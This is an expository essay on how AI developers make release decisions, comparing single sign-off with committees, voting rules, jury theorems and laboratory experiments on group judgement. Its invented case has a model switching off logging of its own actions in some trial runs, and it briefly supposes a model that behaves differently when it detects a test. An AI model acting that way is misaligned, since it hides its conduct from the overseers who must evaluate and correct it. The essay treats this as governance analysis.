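# Committees and single sign-off in safety review and release decisions

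## Who may decide: committees, single sign-off and mixtures of the two

Organisations that make hazardous products need a rule about who may release them. They can give the decision to one person, such as a chief executive or head of safety, or to a group that votes. They can also have a group examine the evidence and one person decide. AI developers face this choice whenever they finish a model. Their release decision is whether to make the model available, to outsiders or to their own staff, or hold it back. Some have a safety review board, a standing group that examines the safety evidence and advises on, approves or blocks releases.

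In an invented case, a company has a new model ready and the launch is five days away. A tester reports that in 3 of 40 trial runs the model, asked to tidy up some code, switched off the logging of its own actions. She does not know whether the model or the test set-up is at fault, and she wants two more weeks to find out. The product team is fairly sure it is the set-up.

Suppose one executive decides whether to release a model. He talks to the product lead and may read the tester's report, a summary of it, or neither. If he signs, the model goes out on time and everybody knows who approved it. If a committee of five decides by majority vote and the tester is the only member who votes against release, the model still goes out. If release requires every member's agreement, her vote blocks it until she changes her mind or the committee's membership changes. If the committee only advises the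 executive, he can release a model that all five members wanted to delay, or hold back one that all five wanted to release.

### Decision rights, sign-off, advice and veto

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992), Jensen and Meckling define a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". They use "power" to mean that a party's decision will take effect. By that standard, the advisory committee has no decision right over the launch, however persuasive its members are, because whoever holds that right may disregard their advice.

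Sign-off is formal approval by a named person, without which a decision does not take effect. A veto is the power of one person or body to stop a decision that others favour. Anyone whose sign-off the rules require therefore has a veto, but a veto is only part of the right to decide. The tester on the unanimous committee can stop the launch but cannot authorise it alone, while the executive who decides alone can do both. The executive makes a hierarchical decision, meaning that one person in a chain of command decides, with or without advice, and only someone higher up can overrule the decision. The two voting committees make collective decisions.

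It also matters what else the signer does. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps: initiation (somebody proposes), ratification (somebody chooses which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. Sign-off is ratification. Their hypothesis is that where the people making decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive keep ratification and monitoring apart from initiation and implementation. An executive who planned the launch and also signs for it has merged the two; an executive with no part in the launch has not, and "one person signs" describes both. (Fama and Jensen had owners' money in mind. The people whom a bad release harms may own no shares at all, so the argument carries over to safety by analogy only.)

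A committee's veto may also be weaker than it looks. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a company can bind itself by contract to an outside board, but that making an internal board's decisions legally binding is very difficult, if not impossible. Senior management can also disband an internal board. Advisers still have some leverage, since they can publish their view or resign over it. Schuett and colleagues also describe intermediate arrangements, such as a binding decision that the company's directors may override with the same voting majority as the board reached, or a power to delay a deployment but not forbid it. In the invented case, a right to delay by two weeks would give the tester everything she asked for.

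### Majority, unanimity, consensus and consent

A majority rule requires more than half the votes, counted from either all members or only those present. Schuett and colleagues note that on a board of ten, a majority of all members is six, but if seven turn up, a majority of those present is four. If the committee of five counted only those present and three turned up, two people could release the model. A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, guards against this. A qualified majority requires a larger share of the votes, such as two thirds, and unanimity requires everyone to agree.

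Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a threshold or quorum can bias a board towards inaction. In a release decision, the effect of inaction depends on the default. If the committee must vote to release the model, deadlock holds it back. If the launch is already scheduled and the committee must vote to stop it, deadlock lets it go ahead. Under a unanimity rule, a single member can block the release in the first case and keep the others from stopping it in the second, so a company that says its board decides unanimously could mean either.

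Consensus is both a process and a threshold for making decisions. The group discusses and amends a proposal until nobody maintains an objection, though members may still dislike the result. The official definition in international standards work, reproduced in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), is looser. It requires general agreement, with no important interested party maintaining its opposition on a substantive issue, and a note adds that this need not mean unanimity. Somebody then has to judge which parties are important, and a lone tester might not qualify. Community groups often use a stricter rule. Sociocracy For All's *The Difference Between Whole-Group Consensus and Dynamic Governance/Sociocracy* describes a practice in which a member with doubts can stand aside and let the proposal pass, but anyone can in theory block it by saying "I don't like it".

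Under the consent rule, which comes from sociocracy (a method of running organisations through small self-governing groups), a proposal passes unless someone gives a reasoned objection. The chair asks "Do you object?", whereas a consensus group would ask "Do you agree?" A member can accept a proposal that isn't her first choice if it falls within what Sociocracy For All calls her range of tolerance. She may not abstain, and if she objects, she must show that the proposal does harm.

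Holacracy, a related system with a written constitution, sets four tests for an objection. The objector has to argue that the proposal would reduce the group's capacity to do its work; that it would hamper a role she represents; that the problem would not exist without the proposal; and that the harm either would certainly follow or would come before the group had an adequate chance to adapt. Our tester could meet the last test more easily if the company planned to publish the model for anyone to download, because it could not recall the copies. If the company ran the model on its own computers, it could switch it off. The facilitator of the meeting may judge only whether she has argued each point logically, not whether her argument is accurate or important, so he could not dismiss three runs in forty as trivial.

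People who use these methods disagree about tests for objections. Holacracy's *Facilitator Basics* advises treating an objection as valid by default and lets the objector judge it against the constitution's criteria. Sociocracy.info's *Decisions and Power* rejects qualifying tests, arguing that people's reasons for objecting shouldn't be examined when their reasons for consenting aren't. This argument is persuasive in a safety review, where a product team may be asking for a standard of proof that early test results cannot meet. But without any test, consent is hard to distinguish from unanimity.

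Under Holacracy's rules, a group may set a time limit after which silence counts as no objection, and it may adopt proposals in a meeting without regard to absent members, so a tester on leave could lose her chance to object. The consent process covers only roles, policies and elections. Ordinary operational decisions belong to whoever leads the relevant role, who may act alone within the rules. A product launch would normally be one of these decisions, so an organisation can set its rules by consent and still launch products on a single sign-off. The tester could stop a launch only if an earlier policy required her permission, or if her role controlled something the launch needed.

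### Information, influence and the right to decide

Writers on management often describe an organisation as open or flat without saying whether its members share information, influence or the right to decide.

A company shares information when, for example, every employee can read the test results. It shares influence when people other than the appointed leader direct and persuade the team, which researchers call shared leadership. Wassenaar, Pearce and Lorinkova (2025) describe shared leadership as an interactive process that shifts influence to whoever has the most relevant knowledge and skill for the task. They contrast it with vertical leadership, a role that one person holds. A company shares the decision right, an arrangement called participatory governance, when members or staff regularly take part in decisions that managers otherwise make.

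Wegge, Jeppesen and colleagues (2010) treat participation in the organisation, shared leadership and organisational democracy as separate concepts, each with its own measuring instruments. Others distinguish them less clearly. Ulhøi and Müller (2014), for example, write that shared leadership involves increased participation in organisational decision-making for the individual member, which could mean that her opinion counts for more or that she has a vote.

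Any of the three can occur without the others. The company with a single executive could share every test log with staff and still ignore their conclusions. It could have a tester whose judgement everyone trusts but who has no formal say and works from results that few others see. Or it could show staff a one-page summary from the product team and then hold a staff vote on the launch. Hundreds of people would then hold the decision right, but hardly any would know about the logging. So a finding that shared leadership helps teams does not by itself support giving the team a vote on releases.

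Matching decision rights to knowledge matters because passing knowledge on takes time and effort. Jensen and Meckling see two ways to do it: pass the knowledge to the person who decides, or give the decision to the person who knows. Passing it on takes more than sending a memo, because the recipient has to understand it well enough to act. They also make a point that applies closely to safety testing. After the event, it is often obvious that one critical fact could have been passed on easily, but beforehand nobody knew which fact would be critical, so someone would have had to pass on all the material that contained it. The executive who never heard about the logging may have received two hundred pages of test results. Giving the decision to the tester would solve that problem, but she may know little about what a delay costs or about risks that other teams have found.

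### Four measures

The arrangements can be compared on four measures. Two of them are wrong releases, where the organisation releases something it should have held back, and wrong holds, where it holds back or delays something that was safe. If the fault turns out to be in the test set-up, the two weeks the tester asked for were a wrong hold, even though the request was reasonable.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) presents an economic model of how organisations screen projects, in which there is a trade-off between these two errors. When a committee of fixed size requires more members to agree, it approves fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. Wrong releases are easier to see than wrong refusals, because a wrong release may cause public harm, while outsiders have almost no way to learn that a withheld model would have been harmless. Counting errors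 also leaves out how serious each one was.

The time to decide runs from the request until a yes or no takes effect. Discussion takes up much of it. Sah and Stiglitz calculate that if each member needs time r to convey what they know, a committee of n members needs nr when everyone listens at once and nr(n − 1) when members talk in pairs. For five members who need an hour each, that is 5 hours together or 20 hours in pairs. Waiting for a meeting can cause more delay than the discussion itself. A board that meets four times a year, as Google once planned for an outside advisory council, is of little use for a launch five days away unless it can also meet at short notice.

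The last measure is accountability, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. A single signer is easy to identify, but can be held to account only if someone above them has the standing to ask questions and the power to act on the answers. This is a problem when the signer is the chief executive. A committee can answer as a body, and its members can answer for their individual votes if the minutes record them.

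### When several executives must all sign

Many companies that say they rely on individual sign-off require several signatures. Suppose the heads of testing, product and safety must approve a model in turn, followed by the chief executive. Each of them decides alone, unlike the members of a committee, but the model is released only if all four approve. Sah and Stiglitz make the general point that a hierarchy of n levels accepts a project on the same condition as a committee of n members that requires unanimity.

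The sequence still matters, because all four committee members evaluate every model, while each person in the chain evaluates only what the previous one has passed. If the head of testing turns a model down, the chain needs one evaluation instead of four, but the chief executive may never hear of the model, and nobody corrects the decision if it was wrong. For a model that everyone approves, the chain saves no work and is likely to be slower, because each person waits for the one before.

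The equivalence rests on two simplifications. Sah and Stiglitz assume that members pass on only a yes or a no, whereas the tester on a real committee can explain what she saw and perhaps change three votes. They also assume that a person errs about as often in one structure as in another, though they grant that structure generally affects how people judge. The chief executive might barely read the file if three people had already signed it. The company would then have four signatures but perhaps only one thorough review, and after an accident each signer could blame the other three.

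### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A mathematical model shows what follows if people err in the ways it assumes, but not whether they do. In the laboratory, experimenters can assign groups to different rules at random and so claim that the rule caused the difference, though usually only for volunteers with little at stake. Statistics from working organisations cover decisions with real stakes, but it is harder to tell what caused the results because a firm that sets up a review board may have been more careful in the first place. Case records of participatory organisations follow an arrangement over years, though many of the people involved chose to live with it. Accident investigators can often reconstruct who knew what and who signed in more detail than any academic could obtain, but they start from disasters, and launches that a board delayed for no good reason are rarely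 investigated. AI developers' published frameworks set out who formally holds the right to decide, but not who exercises it in practice.

No known study has randomly assigned AI developers to different review structures. Such a study seems unlikely because there are so few developers and they all guard their launch plans. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues thought that even the design of AI ethics boards, a narrower question, was understudied.

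## What mathematical models predict about errors and incentives

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what is still the best-known argument for letting groups decide. In his model, a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and one of the answers is correct. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right (the competence condition) and that whether one member is right does not affect the chance that another is (the independence condition). Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, counting only odd numbers to avoid ties, and a group's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

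If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three members is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted slightly towards heads, which will almost certainly show more heads than tails over enough tosses. If members do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 2%.

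In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey, *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) point out that larger groups can do worse when members differ in competence. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, so the best reviewer would do better alone. This is an argument for single sign-off, but only if the company knows who its best reviewer is, and any proxy for competence may mislead.

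Overall accuracy also means little when unsafe models are rare. If 5% of models are unsafe, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 95% of the time. Later versions of the theorem therefore require members to do better than chance in each possible state of the world. For example, a juror must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when he is innocent. For a release decision, that means looking at wrong releases and wrong holds separately.

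### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

Sah and Stiglitz built their models around these two errors. In an article of 1986, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, they compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs everyone's approval in turn, with a polyarchy, in which any one unit can approve a project and a project that one unit turns down can still go to another. Their 1988 article added committees in which at least k of the n members must approve. If each member independently approves a given kind of project with probability p, Sah and Stiglitz calculate the committee's probability of approving it as

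h(k, n) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly j members approve, and the sum covers every case in which enough of them do. Setting k = n gives the hierarchy's probability, p^n, and setting k = 1 gives the polyarchy's, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose that each reviewer passes a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If two of three must approve, an unsafe model gets through with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The same calculation for the other rules gives these error rates:

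| Who must approve | Unsafe models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

A majority vote of three reviewers releases fewer unsafe models and holds back fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. Requiring all three to approve nearly eliminates unsafe releases but holds back more than a quarter of the safe models. Few companies would deliberately let any one of three reviewers approve a release, but a company could end up with that rule if its product teams can take a rejected model to a different reviewer.

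A company choosing between majority rule and unanimity has to compare the harm from wrong releases with the harm from wrong holds. Take 1,000 models, of which 50 are unsafe. A majority releases about 5 of the unsafe models and holds back about 27 of the safe ones. Unanimity releases 0.4 unsafe models on average and holds back 257 safe ones. Unanimity therefore prevents 4.8 wrong releases but adds 231 wrong holds, or about 48 for each wrong release prevented. It is the better rule if a wrong release does more than about 48 times as much harm as a wrong hold.

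Suppose the odds that a model is safe are 19 to 1 before review, and each of three reviewers approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth. After two approvals and one refusal, the odds are 19 × 4.5 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 48 to 1. Majority and unanimity rules differ only on models with this split vote, which a majority rule would release and a unanimity rule would hold back.

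A model that sometimes gives rude answers probably doesn't meet the threshold of 48, whereas one that could help somebody build a weapon might exceed it many times over. The threshold falls to about 10 if one model in five is unsafe, and rises to about 250 if one in a hundred is. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee should require more approvals when the projects it faces are worse.

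They also prove that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. With the same reviewers as before, requiring four approvals out of five would release 0.7% of unsafe models and hold back 8.1% of safe ones. Both rates are lower than with three out of three. Requiring all five would hold back 41% of safe models. For a committee of five, four approvals is the best rule whenever a wrong release is between 27 and about 970 times as harmful as a wrong hold. A company considering a stricter rule may therefore gain more by adding reviewers, provided they are as good and as independent as its current ones.

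Extra reviewers take time. A committee of three always carries out three evaluations, while a chain of three signers averages 2.6. A polyarchy of three averages 1.2, because most models are safe and the first reviewer usually approves. In this example, a company that replaces its committee with a chain of signatures saves only about an eighth of the reading and waits longer for a decision.

Sah and Stiglitz remark in a footnote that an economy of many firms is roughly a polyarchy of hierarchies. This matters when several firms could release a dangerous product. If five developers each have an equally unsafe model and each requires three independent approvals, the chance that at least one releases its model is 3.9%, almost five times the chance for a single developer. A review process that seems strict within one company may therefore be much less strict across an industry.

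### When reviewers share their evidence

All these figures assume that voters' errors are independent, which a secret ballot does not ensure. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that people who never influence each other's votes may still make the same mistake because something has influenced them all. They may have read the same evidence, learned the same methods, or sat in the same hot, noisy room. If one of them is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

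Suppose that half the time the three reviewers all reach the same judgement because they have read the same report, and that otherwise they judge independently. When they follow the report, they let through 20% of unsafe models, as a single reviewer would. When they judge independently, requiring unanimity lets through 0.8%. Overall, unanimity wrongly releases 10.4% of unsafe models, thirteen times the figure for fully independent reviewers. Wrong holds fall only from 27.1% to 18.6%, so the company still holds back many safe models while losing much of the protection against unsafe ones.

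A majority rule also gets worse, with wrong releases rising from 10.4% to 15.2% and wrong holds from 2.8% to 6.4%. The break-even point between majority and unanimity stays at 48, because the two rules produce the same decision whenever the reviewers all agree. But choosing the right rule brings only half as much benefit.

Reviewers who read the same report might still be independent if we take its contents as given, but this makes it harder to assume that they are competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey discusses both this argument and the problem with it. The competence condition requires members to do better than chance in every case, and it fails when a report is misleading, because most people who read it will be wrong. Taking more of the reviewers' shared circumstances as given makes their independence more plausible, but it also makes the competence condition less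 plausible.

Dietrich and Spiekermann assume only that members are competent more often than not. For any margin, their chance of being right must exceed one half by that margin at least as often as it falls short by it. Majority votes are then still more reliable in larger groups, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the shared facts point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. If a developer's test results mislead their readers one time in ten, a majority vote among those readers will be wrong at least one time in ten, however many of them there are.

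This applies to the tester who saw the model switch off its logging in 3 of 40 runs. If a committee of five has read only the product team's summary, its five votes rest on little more than one piece of evidence. Five people who had each run their own tests would be closer to the independent voters Condorcet had in mind, though their tests might still all fail for the same reason. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of doctors who run separate tests for a virus on the same patient, whose physiology might spoil every test. A model that behaved differently whenever it detected a test would pose the same problem.

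Discussion makes members' judgements more alike, which seems to reduce their independence, but it also gives each member more information. Dietrich and Spiekermann expect the added information to matter more in most cases, though they grant that groups sometimes spread bad evidence or follow a bad leader. This assumes that members share what they know. In laboratory experiments they often don't, even when they have no reason to hide anything, and in some game-theoretic models they have an incentive to withhold information.

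### Voting against one's own evidence

In the models of Condorcet and of Sah and Stiglitz, each person votes according to their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who also consider what the others' votes imply. The jury must be unanimous to convict, which corresponds to a board that must be unanimous to release.

Suppose a panel of three must agree unanimously to release a model, and one reviewer has seen a bad sign. She wants only for the company to make the right decision. Her vote makes a difference only if both colleagues approve, since otherwise the model isn't released. But if both approve, they have presumably seen good signs, and with two good signs and one bad one, the odds that the model is safe are 48 to 1. If she thinks a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong hold, she should approve the model despite the bad sign.

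Her reasoning depends on the others voting honestly. If all of them reasoned like her, they would always approve, and their votes would carry no information. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no member could gain by changing only their own strategy. In this example, with a cost ratio of 20 and all three reviewers following the same strategy, each approves about 14% of the time after seeing a bad sign. Wrong releases come to 3.1%, compared with 0.8% under honest voting.

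Adding reviewers makes a unanimous panel worse at stopping unsafe models. On a panel of twelve, a reviewer's vote matters only if the other eleven approve. She can therefore assume that they have, and her own bad sign seems to count for very little. In equilibrium she approves about 75% of the time after seeing a bad sign. The panel releases 7.3% of unsafe models, more than twice as many as the panel of three, and still holds back about a quarter of the safe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove more generally that under unanimity both errors may be frequent, and that the risk of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury. Under any rule that requires a fixed smaller share of the votes, the risk of a mistake goes to zero as the jury grows.

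The problem arises only when a wrong release is not too much worse than a wrong hold. If it is more than 48 times as bad, the reviewer on the panel of three does best to vote honestly, because odds of 48 to 1 are no longer good enough for her. Unanimity becomes the better rule at the same threshold. Members of this panel therefore have a reason to vote against their evidence only when the rule is too strict given how bad the two errors are, and a less strict rule would then restore honest voting. For the panel of twelve, the ratio would have to exceed 36 million before honest voting was best, so the problem is mainly a concern for large boards that require unanimity.

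*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that in groups of three and six deciding by unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own information pointed to innocence. Individual votes roughly matched the model's prediction, but group decisions departed from it. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention that voters may be unable or unwilling to make the calculations behind strategic voting, or may care about voting sincerely. Reviewers whose names and votes go into the minutes have an additional reason to vote sincerely, since after an accident it would be a poor explanation that they had assumed the others had better information.

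### Discussion before the vote

Real jurors talk to each other, and a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial rather than a conviction or an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds each of these features to the model. Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's conclusion, with either one, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity makes errors less likely than any other rule does.

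Coughlan represents discussion as a straw poll. Each member privately reports what they saw, everyone learns the totals, and then they hold the binding vote. If the reports are honest, the reviewer who saw a bad sign no longer has to infer what her colleagues know by assuming that her vote is decisive. All three know that there are two good signs and one bad. If they also agree on how bad each kind of mistake would be, they will agree on what to do, so the voting rule makes no difference.

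This holds only if the reviewers agree on how bad each kind of error is. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) analyzes a jury of three in which two members would convict only if all three pieces of evidence pointed to guilt, while the third would convict on one. The equivalent for a release is two cautious reviewers who want three good test results and a keen one who needs only one. Each has seen a single result, and all three must approve the release.

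The keen reviewer will report a good result even when he has seen a bad one. His report can change the outcome only if both of his colleagues have seen good results, because otherwise they will block the model anyway. If they have, he wants the model released despite his own result, and his false report leads them to approve a model they would have held back had they known the truth. Lying carries no risk for him, because he can still refuse his own approval if the others' reports are bad enough to give even him doubts. Coughlan finds that no voting rule can secure full sharing of information when members know that their thresholds differ.

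Austen-Smith and Feddersen also consider members who are unsure how cautious their colleagues are. Under unanimity, this uncertainty changes nothing, because they prove that full sharing requires everyone to know that all members always want the same thing. Under majority rule, uncertainty can encourage honest sharing because a lie might backfire. If the keen reviewer's two colleagues are as keen as he is and have both seen bad results, his false report could lead them to release a model on which all three results were bad, which even he does not want.

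In their example, where guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, he does best to tell the truth if

((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / (p³ + (1 − p)³),

where p is the chance that a piece of evidence points the right way and q is the chance that any given colleague is cautious. If the evidence is right 80% of the time, he tells the truth as long as q is no more than about 64%. If it is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 81%. Better evidence makes him more honest because it makes it likelier that the others have seen what he has seen.

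Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that requiring members to declare their biases before a discussion works against full sharing of information, though many organisations have such a rule for conflicts of interest. At an AI developer the rule may make little practical difference, since everybody already knows roughly what the head of product wants, and there is no uncertainty that might have encouraged him to speak honestly.

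But the conclusion depends on nobody being able to check what a member reports, and safety reviews often use evidence that people can check. If the tester sends the logs of all forty runs to every member, the keen reviewer cannot pass them off as clean. He can still keep quiet about a test only he knows about, or describe an ambiguous result as favorably as possible. The incentive to mislead therefore matters most for informal knowledge, such as an engineer's feeling that something is wrong.

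### Effort, reputation and real authority

Each additional signature also makes the others matter less. Sah and Stiglitz observe that the more important a decision is, the more people must approve it, and the smaller the part each person plays. They suggest that this explains why people in seemingly important positions feel powerless. Dietrich and Spiekermann allow that members of large bodies may also feel less responsible and put in less effort.

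The worked example shows roughly how careless signers must be to undo the benefit of requiring several signatures. One careful reviewer passes 20% of unsafe models. Three signers who must all approve also pass 20% if each trusts the other two and lets through 58%. If they are no more likely to approve safe models than before, the company is then worse off than with the single reviewer, because it still holds back 27.1% of safe models.

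*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee whose members want outsiders to think they are well informed. Good experts who study the same question tend to reach the same answer, so outsiders take open disagreement as a sign that some of the experts are not very good. The members therefore keep their disagreements private and agree in public. An executive who receives a unanimous recommendation from such a board learns little about how sure its members were, and may not hear about the tester's doubts.

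Visser and Swank also find that reputation makes an unconventional decision more attractive, because a committee that departs from what everyone expected seems well informed. At a company where release is the normal outcome, that would tempt a board to hold models back. Critics of AI developers usually fear the opposite. The effect depends heavily on whom the members want to impress, since outside experts might admire a refusal but the product team whose launch it delays probably would not.

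Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, analyse the single decider. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects are worthwhile. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his favourite and she approves it. She approves because a project chosen blindly could be disastrous, and their interests overlap enough that his recommendation is better for her than no project.

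If a superior is informed with probability E and her subordinate with probability e, she exercises real authority with probability E and he does with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose an executive masters the safety file for 30% of launches and a product lead knows his model well in 90% of cases. The executive signs for every launch, but she relies on her own judgment for only 30% of them and follows the product lead on 63%. In the remaining 7%, neither knows enough to recommend anything.

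The executive could read more files, but in this model a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding things out. Aghion and Tirole also name conditions that strengthen the subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded superior and an urgent decision, and both may well be present when a launch is five days away.

The argument applies to boards as much as to executives. A safety review board with a binding veto will tend to follow the product team if that team runs the tests and writes the summaries. A tester with no vote may have more real authority than a board member if her reports go straight to the person who decides. This deference is sensible only where interests overlap. An executive who believes the product lead would recommend launching anything learns nothing from the recommendation, and needs another source of information or a policy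 of holding back when in doubt.

### What the models leave out

These models treat a deadline as, at most, a penalty for delay. Sah and Stiglitz include such a penalty, but they assume that reviewers judge as well on the last evening as in the first week. If reviewers skim when they are hurried, p changes, and a rule that works best with careful readers may work poorly five days before a launch.

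In the voting models, no reviewer has a boss who can sack them or pass them over for promotion. Members care about making the right decision and, in Visser and Swank's version, about looking competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an older model that comes closer, in which members copy an opinion leader with some probability. If two junior reviewers always copied the head of product, the three approvals would amount to one, with his error rates. If he wanted the launch for commercial reasons, those rates would be worse than an impartial reviewer's, and a calculation that counted three separate approvals would not show this.

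Finally, the mathematical models leave out options other than release and hold. Coughlan's mistrial comes closest to a third option, and including it was enough to change the conclusion about unanimity. A developer can also test for longer, release the model to a few customers, or switch off the feature that worries people. With such options, holding a model back might mean two weeks' delay instead of cancellation. A wrong hold would then do far less harm, and a given wrong release would be more likely to be over 48 times as harmful as a wrong hold.

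Extra time can also improve reviewers' judgements. If two more weeks of testing cut each reviewer's chance of passing an unsafe model from 20% to 10%, a majority of three would release 2.8% of unsafe models instead of 10.4%, without holding back more safe ones. Changing the voting rule for the same three reviewers could reduce unsafe releases only by holding back more safe models.

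## What laboratory experiments show about groups and leaders

The economist Alan Blinder left his post as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve with the impression that committees are slow to act. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) describes two experiments, mostly with Princeton undergraduates, that tested whether committees are slow and whether they decide better than their members would alone.

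In one experiment, students watched a computer draw balls from an electronic urn that started half blue and half red. At a random point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the students had to guess which. They earned 60 points for a right answer and lost one point for each draw between the change and the guess. A hundred students each played 30 rounds alone and 60 in a group of five, where they could talk freely.

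Groups named the right colour in 89.3% of rounds and individuals in 84.3%. The improvement is real but much smaller than Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent voters. If five people are each right 84.3% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. These students could not err independently, because all five members of a group saw the same balls. When Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds of each kind of play, in which many students were still learning the game, the groups' advantage fell from 5 percentage points to 2.9.

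The other experiment put students in charge of a simulated economy. They set the interest rate for twenty quarters and tried to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. At a random moment a lasting change in demand hit the economy, and they had to spot it among smaller disturbances and respond. Groups averaged 88.3 points out of 100, and individuals 85.3. Groups made their first move in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, and individuals 15.7%.

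Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar game for the Bank of England with 170 students at the London School of Economics and found a much larger gap. Committees of five averaged 68 points and individuals 41. Practice explains part of the gap, since individuals averaged 51 in their last four rounds, but that was still 17 points below the committees. Some individuals also scored far below zero, whereas the only negative committee score was −1.8. The computer set each committee's interest rate at the median of its members' votes, so one extreme vote had little effect. This protection against the worst decisions may be worth more than a higher average where a single bad decision can do great harm.

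Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students at Berkeley, in groups of four or eight. Groups again did better than individuals, scoring 86.6 points against 81.1. The figures for all four comparisons are below. Scores come from different games, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | Group score | Individual score | Evidence gathered by groups | Evidence gathered by individuals |
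|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, Princeton | 86.8 | 83.7 | 6.60 draws | 6.40 draws |
| Interest rates, Princeton | 88.3 | 85.3 | 2.30 quarters | 2.45 quarters |
| Interest rates, London | 68 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Interest rates, Berkeley | 86.6 | 81.1 | about 3.3 quarters | about 3.3 quarters |

The Berkeley gap reflects the effect of practice as well as the effect of deciding together. In the four versions of that experiment, students averaged 76 to 78 points alone at the start, 84 to 88 in groups, and 83 to 85 when they played alone again. In one version they did slightly better alone afterwards than their groups had done. An experienced individual may therefore perform nearly as well as a group, although some of these students' experience came from working in one.

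### Whether groups were slower

None of the differences in the last two columns is statistically significant. But those columns count only how many draws or quarters of data people wanted to see before acting, not how long they talked. Blinder and Morgan did not record clock time, though they were "quite certain" that groups took longer. Measuring delay by the amount of data was reasonable, because the length of a central bank committee's meetings matters little if the committee reacts to the right data.

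The time needed for a release decision includes both testing and meeting. A committee that asks for no more testing than one person would doesn't lengthen the test programme, but it still has to meet. The experiments leave out any wait for a meeting, because the students were already sitting around one screen and faced no deadline.

Requiring unanimity did not slow groups down in Blinder and Morgan's urn game. Groups under majority rule were right 89.2% of the time after an average lag of 6.85 draws, and groups that had to be unanimous were right 89.5% of the time after 6.34. Blinder and Morgan found it hard to tell by watching which rule a group was under. One group agreed unanimously to decide by majority vote, and once three or four students in a group agreed, the others did too almost immediately.

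This result doesn't contradict the mathematical models in which the choice between majority and unanimity changes the error rates several-fold. The students had all seen the same evidence and all earned the same money from a right answer, and under those conditions Coughlan's model also predicts that the voting rule makes no difference. A head of product and a safety tester have different evidence and different incentives, so the result may not apply to them. It is also unclear why the last one or two students gave way. Blinder and Morgan suggest peer pressure or a wish to be cooperative, and a veto is of little use if the person holding it gives in to either.

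### The best member, and the missing comparison

A company that favours single sign-off will say that it means to appoint its best reviewer, so committees should be compared with their best members. In the London experiment, committees averaged 68 points and the best individual in each committee averaged 65 when playing alone, a difference that is only weakly significant. When Lombardelli and colleagues instead picked out the best player by the final solo rounds, committees did no better than that player, though they still beat everyone else. They note that the best person may be hard to identify in advance. In the Princeton urn game, individual differences in skill were mostly indistinguishable from luck, so there was hardly a best player to identify.

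Working together can worsen performance when skills differ widely and the weaker partner's opinion counts for too much. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes perceptual experiments in which partners of similar ability did better together than alone, while partners of unequal ability did worse together than the better one did alone.

All these experiments compared a group with a person who had nobody to consult, whereas an executive who signs for a release can normally draw on reports and colleagues. In half of the London committee rounds, members could not speak to each other and saw only each other's votes. These silent committees averaged 69 points and the committees that talked averaged 67, which is no real difference. The silent committees also did better than their median member did alone, and Lombardelli and colleagues think that members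 learned from watching each other's choices. An executive who saw five recommendations before deciding might gain much of the same benefit, but none of these experiments gave anyone that role.

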